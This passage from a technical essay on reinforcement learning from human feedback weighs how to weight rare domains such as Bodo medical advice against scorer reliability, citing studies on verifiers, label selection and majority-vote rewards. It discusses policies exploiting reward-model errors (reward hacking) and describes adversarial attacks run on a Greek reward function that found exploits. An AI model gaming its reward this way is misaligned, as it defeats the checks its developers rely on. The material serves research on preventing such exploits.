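In principle, a support constraint limits the effect of a domain weight better than a KL penalty, because even a very large weight can only shift probability among supported responses. But the constraint does not protect against an undesirable pattern that is already common in the data, such as a phrase that appears in 5% of responses. It can also exclude correct answers. If the behavior policy almost never uses the right technical term in a small language, the constraint may treat the term as unsupported, and upweighting the domain would not help the policy learn it.

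### A claim that caution backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO on general preferences, with β set to 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version by reinforcement learning on school mathematics, with an ensemble of three small reward models as the proxy and exact answers as the true reward. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

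They report a rank correlation of 1.0 for this ordering and call it significant. Three values can fall in six orders, so chance would produce this one a sixth of the time, and no rank correlation over three points can be significant at the usual 5% level.

The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It divides the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, subtracts the true reward from the proxy, and adds up only the positive gaps. The gap was negative for most of training. Sahoo and colleagues interpret this as the proxy overestimating performance, but by their definition a negative gap means that the true reward rose more than the proxy, relative to where each started.

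With the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula divides by the starting value plus only about one ten-millionth, so it would produce such a number if measured accuracy rose from zero to roughly 36%. If that is what happened, the extreme value reflects better performance in mathematics.

The proposed mechanism has little support either. The researchers argue that a high β makes responses less varied, which makes the policy easier to mislead. But measured variety was nearly identical in all three versions, and they prove in their appendix that a higher β should increase variety. Raising β also increased the penalty during reinforcement learning, so the experiment changed two things at once.

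The study therefore gives no good reason to avoid conservative training. A fairer test would keep the later penalty fixed, use more values of β with several runs each, and report accuracy without dividing by the starting value. Caution in an early stage may still offer little protection later, since a policy that stays close to general preference data may then be scored by a reward model trained on little data from the next domain.

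## Coverage against exploitation: more weight, more labels or better checks

Giving a rare domain too little weight leaves the policy almost untrained there, but putting too much weight on an unreliable score can train the policy on the scorer's mistakes. Lowering the weight wherever the score is uncertain can bring back the neglect that rebalancing is meant to avoid, because scores tend to be most uncertain where data are scarce.

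Neglect of a sparse language can also perpetuate itself. If the policy trains on few Bodo prompts, it writes few new Bodo answers for labelers to judge. The reward model then stays uncertain about Bodo, and a cautious developer keeps the weight low. The developer can break this loop by spending more on labels where the reward model is uncertain, while still training the policy cautiously there, as pessimistic methods do. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes collection methods that add a bonus for responses whose value is uncertain but potentially high.

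### The case for rebalancing

The amount of data in a domain is a poor guide to how much its users need a good model. A Bodo speaker who gets a poor medical answer may have few of the alternatives available to an English speaker. Training in proportion to the existing data gives most of the improvement to people already well served. Zhou and colleagues warn that it amplifies biases already in the data.

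Overall scores barely reflect the problem, and even accuracy within the domain can hide it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) found this for Greek. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) was in Greek, even when the question was. A user who reads only Greek could get the right answer but couldn't check how the model reached it. Greek also took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so the same token limit left room for less than half as much reasoning.

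Even if developers leave a rare domain out of training, training on other domains changes the policy's answers there, and people will use the model there whether or not anyone has checked those answers. The shortage of labels also partly reflects what developers chose to collect in the past. If they now respond to that shortage with a low weight, they add to the disadvantage that users in that domain already have from the missing labels.

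Fairness is a reason to give neglected users better answers, and a higher weight does that only if the score favors better answers. On the Santali safety pairs in the audits, a reward model preferred the worse answer more often than the better one, so upweighting that score could harm the users it was meant to help. But withholding the weight and doing nothing else would not improve their answers. Fairness is therefore at least as strong a reason to improve the score as to raise the weight.

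Collecting more votes may not be enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority. A developer who averages Bodo speakers' judgments with everyone else's could build the same neglect into the reward model.

### Three ways to spend a budget

Suppose a developer can afford one of three things for a rare domain: a higher weight, new labels or a better verifier. If the verifier's errors are random and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, the average push towards right answers is proportional to

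$$\text{share of prompts} \times \text{weight} \times J$$

Doubling the weight then does as much as raising J from 0.3 to 0.6. But a better verifier can also remove errors that the policy might learn to exploit, whereas a higher weight gives those errors more influence.

A higher weight costs almost no money, but it reduces the influence of other domains. It makes most sense when the checks are already good and the domain's only problem is that it has relatively few examples, as with arithmetic in a small language.

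New labels help far more in a rare domain than in a common one. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, adding 900 comparisons raises the maximum true gain by about 20% in a domain that has 100, but by about 0.04% in a domain that has 100,000. This assumes that labels from other domains do not help, which exaggerates the contrast, and that the base model handles the language well enough to learn from the labels.

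A better verifier is the natural choice when the domain already has answer keys but the checker misreads the answers. Gupta and Joshi report widely varying returns from such improvements:

| Improvement | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model rechecks answers that the rules reject | 2.6 to 2.8 points more accuracy | 6% more time per step |
| Larger hybrid of rules and a model | 2.3 points more accuracy | 25.7% more training time |
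| Much more accurate answer checker | 0.8 points more accuracy | Not given |
| Automatic repair of exploitable coding tasks | 9 of 11 tasks repaired | $3.60 |

Accuracy on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how useful a verifier is in training. The repairs took little effort, but coding tasks are unusually easy to fix and retest. Repairing the worst test suites, or using an exact verifier on some steps, helped for similar reasons in the experiments on faulty rewards.

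Sometimes a check can replace labels. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the policy's majority vote proposes an answer to a mathematics problem, and the answer earns the reward only if a formal proof confirms it. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. The method could work for mathematics in any language that the system can translate into formal statements, but not for legal or medical advice.

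### Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who buys labels has to choose both the comparisons and the labelers. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which each labeler has a reliability β (unrelated to the KL coefficient) that multiplies the difference between the two scores. Under this model, when two answers are about equally good, a labeler with twice the β provides four times as much information. One qualified Bodo-speaking nurse may therefore be worth several careless labelers, even at a much higher hourly rate.

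*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing pairs of answers. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt, and an ensemble estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty. Each rule then picked two answers for a language model to judge. The researchers used the resulting labels to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points.

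| Pair chosen for labeling | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that both look strong | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One that looks strong, one that looks weak | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced worse policies than choosing at random. It produced slightly better reward models, but the gain was less than the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant. Pairs with a large expected gap worked best, probably because they gave a clearer signal. Policies did better with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The reduction in pairs needed was smaller for reward models, which took about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the full set chosen without active selection.

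*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. The method picked prompts on which the policy's answers were most varied, then pairs with a large gap in implied reward. It won no more comparisons than random selection, and each round of labeling and training took about 20 times as long. All the candidate answers came from the policy in training. These may differ less in quality than answers from thirty different models, which would leave a selection rule less variation to exploit.

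Active selection did help when training was fragile. Training Gemma-2B on random harmlessness pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points under one judge, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, average accuracy was unchanged. A policy that is weak in a rare language might be similarly fragile, but the study did not test this.

Neither study varied the number of labels by domain. Melikidze and colleagues cite low-resource and expert domains as a reason for their work but leave datasets for those domains to future research. Their selection rule also chooses between answers to a given prompt, so it cannot move labels from English to Bodo. To decide how to divide labels among domains, a developer still has to rely on audits and the argument about diminishing returns.

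### Keeping the labels current

Developers usually keep a reward model current by repeatedly labeling the policy's latest answers and retraining on them. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), this approach has been used for Claude and the Llama models, but it needs many labels because the policy's randomness determines which answers come up.

A baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) is more selective about which pairs to label. In each round, it draws up to 200 sequences of actions from the current policy, adds some from a trusted reference policy, and requests labels for the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most. In a rare domain, this rule could miss errors that all ensemble members share, so reserving some labels for randomly chosen high-scoring answers would be sensible.

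In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving in labels. They updated the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, and used uncertainty to choose what to have labelled. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The method also added a small bonus to every reward signal, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of fresh labels from that of well-chosen ones.

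A developer who can't afford new labels can make better use of the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on existing comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the policy now writes. This improved both the reward model and the final policy. But the method has no relevant comparisons to reweight if no labeler has judged anything like the policy's current Bodo answers.

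*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) shows that old labels can be much less useful for training than current ones, even when they are almost as accurate. In training on majority votes, the current policy's vote was right on 35% of problems and the original model's vote on 33%. But the current votes preserved 98% of the useful part of the update (the part that true answers would also have produced), while the old votes preserved 63%. These were votes on mathematics answers rather than human preferences, so the size of this gap may not carry over to reward models.

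### Labels for a fifth of the problems

The clearest evidence for targeting labels comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained models on about 17,400 mathematics problems but used true answers for only 20% of them. For the rest, they rewarded whichever answer was most common among the policy's eight responses. Training on these majority votes alone improved the policy at first and then made it collapse, because rewarding a wrong majority answer made that mistake more common.

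To decide which labels matter most, the researchers measured how much a true answer would change the advantages in a group:

$$\text{gap} = \lVert A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{vote}} \rVert$$

Suppose four of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If none of the others is right, the gap is 2.8, and getting the true label prevents a bad update but teaches the policy nothing new. If two of the others are right, the gap is 5.0, because the vote would have pushed the policy away from the right answer and the label reverses that push. When the most common answer is already right, the gap is zero and the label changes nothing.

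No one can compute this gap before collecting the label, so the CARE method predicts it with small classifiers trained on the labels collected so far. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Source of the training reward | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
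| Votes, plus true answers for the 20% with the largest gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems did not prevent collapse, and neither did labeling the problems with the most varied answers. Targeting the largest gaps mostly prevented it, and CARE kept training stable. But targeting accounts for only part of CARE's lead. CARE also discards unlabeled problems that it flags as unreliable, which made up 55% of all problems for the two larger models and 70% for the smallest. Random labeling also worked better when the researchers dropped all the unlabeled problems. On the smallest model, choosing problems by the true gap was no better than choosing them at random.

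Discarding problems is risky when the data cover several domains, because a rare domain where the policy is usually wrong could lose most of its problems. The gap also favors problems that the policy sometimes solves, so a domain where the policy almost never succeeds would get few labels. A developer could set aside a minimum number of labels for each domain and use the gap only to choose problems within each domain.

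Methods without any true answers must also choose between using doubtful rewards and dropping them. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) withholds positive reward unless one answer clearly leads, because GRPO gives each response in a small plurality a large advantage. This is safer, but it gives the least positive reward on the questions where the policy is least sure. Gupta and Joshi describe a gentler alternative, which uses a verifier to adjust how much each vote counts. The verifier was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted, yet this method beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Using the same verifier to exclude votes made results worse. A doubtful check can therefore still be useful if it adjusts the weight of votes instead of excluding them.

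### Checking a reward before training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos carefully checked their reward for a Greek-language model before training with it. The fine-tuned model often left out the requested answer line or put the answer in its reasoning. They planned to fix this with reinforcement learning, using a reward computed entirely by fixed rules. They ran 28 attacks on the draft reward, including fluent text with no calculation, lists of guessed numbers and English hidden in code blocks.

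The attacks exposed three exploits, one of which gave full marks to fluent Greek that contained no working. The researchers then required each trace to include an intermediate value other than the answer before it could earn the rewards for behavior. They had also found that an earlier scorer did not recognize 17.500 as the Greek way of writing seventeen and a half thousand, and had marked five out of six such answers wrong. An English-speaking developer could easily miss this kind of fault, and upweighting Greek would not have corrected it.

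They fixed their criteria for success before training and included a run with random rewards. This control matters because random rewards can improve some models by themselves. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which they raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In the Greek experiment, the random rewards changed almost nothing:

| Reward used in training | Answer line missing | Answer leaked into reasoning | Obeyed an instruction to reason in English |
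|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% |
| Random | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% |
| With an added reward for obeying language instructions | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% |

The improvements in format and leakage met the criteria. Obedience to language instructions rose by 9.1 points, less than the 15 the researchers had required to call it trainable. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, but they claimed no gain because changing only the random seed in an earlier experiment had shifted accuracy by 7.7 points.

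Each training run took about 78 GPU-hours, so the control was practical to run. The experiment used one model family and one seed per reward, and Greek has far more resources than Bodo. The training data paired Greek and English problems equally, so the experiment did not test whether a large weight on Greek would have exposed further exploits.

### An example with three domains

Suppose a developer trains on English mathematics, Swahili mathematics and Bodo medical advice, and an audit estimates J at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The developer considers inverse-frequency weights, the same weights capped at 5, and the capped weights multiplied by J. The last scheme is an illustration that no experiment here has tested. Each cell gives a domain's weight and, in brackets, its share of the total weight in training.

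| Domain | Share of prompts | J | Inverse frequency | Capped at 5 | Capped, times J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English mathematics | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 (33%) | 1.1 (67%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Swahili mathematics | 8% | 0.8 | 12.5 (33%) | 5 (27%) | 4.0 (26%) |
| Bodo medical advice | 2% | 0.1 | 50 (33%) | 5 (7%) | 0.5 (1%) |

Inverse-frequency weights give a third of the total weight to a scorer that is barely better than chance. The cap reduces this to 7%, but it also cuts the weight on Swahili mathematics, where the checks are good. Multiplying by J hardly affects Swahili's share, but it leaves Bodo, the domain with the highest priority on fairness grounds, with only 0.8% of the total. That is less than the 2% it would have had without reweighting.

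Bodo's weight recovers only if its checks improve. If expert labels and a better judge raised its J to 0.7, its weight would rise from 0.5 to 3.5 and its share from 0.8% to 5.4%. A developer who adopted such a scheme would therefore need to fund those improvements at the same time, or the low weight would become permanent.

Multiplying by J also penalizes a domain twice, since a scorer with a J of 0.1 already transmits only a tenth of the signal. That may be reasonable if the policy could exploit the scorer's errors, but random errors call for a higher weight, which can make up for slow learning. J alone can't distinguish these cases, because a strict checker and a lenient one can have the same J. A strict checker that passes no wrong answers could safely keep the capped weight.

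The estimate of J is also uncertain. Suppose the Bodo judge passes 50% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. An audit of 50 answers of each kind would give a range for J of about −0.1 to 0.3, so the developer could not tell whether training would help or harm. Ruling out a negative J with 95% confidence would take about 200 of each. A cautious developer who used the low end of the smaller audit's range would give Bodo no weight, only because the audit was small.

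The developer could instead spend the first part of the labeling budget on a larger audit, keep Bodo at its ordinary weight of 1 unless J proved negative, and add the extra weight late in the run. ByteDance's researchers used a similar order, training on coding and mathematics before the full mix of tasks. Starting late would give labelers time to judge the policy's current Bodo answers and leave the policy less time to exploit any remaining errors.
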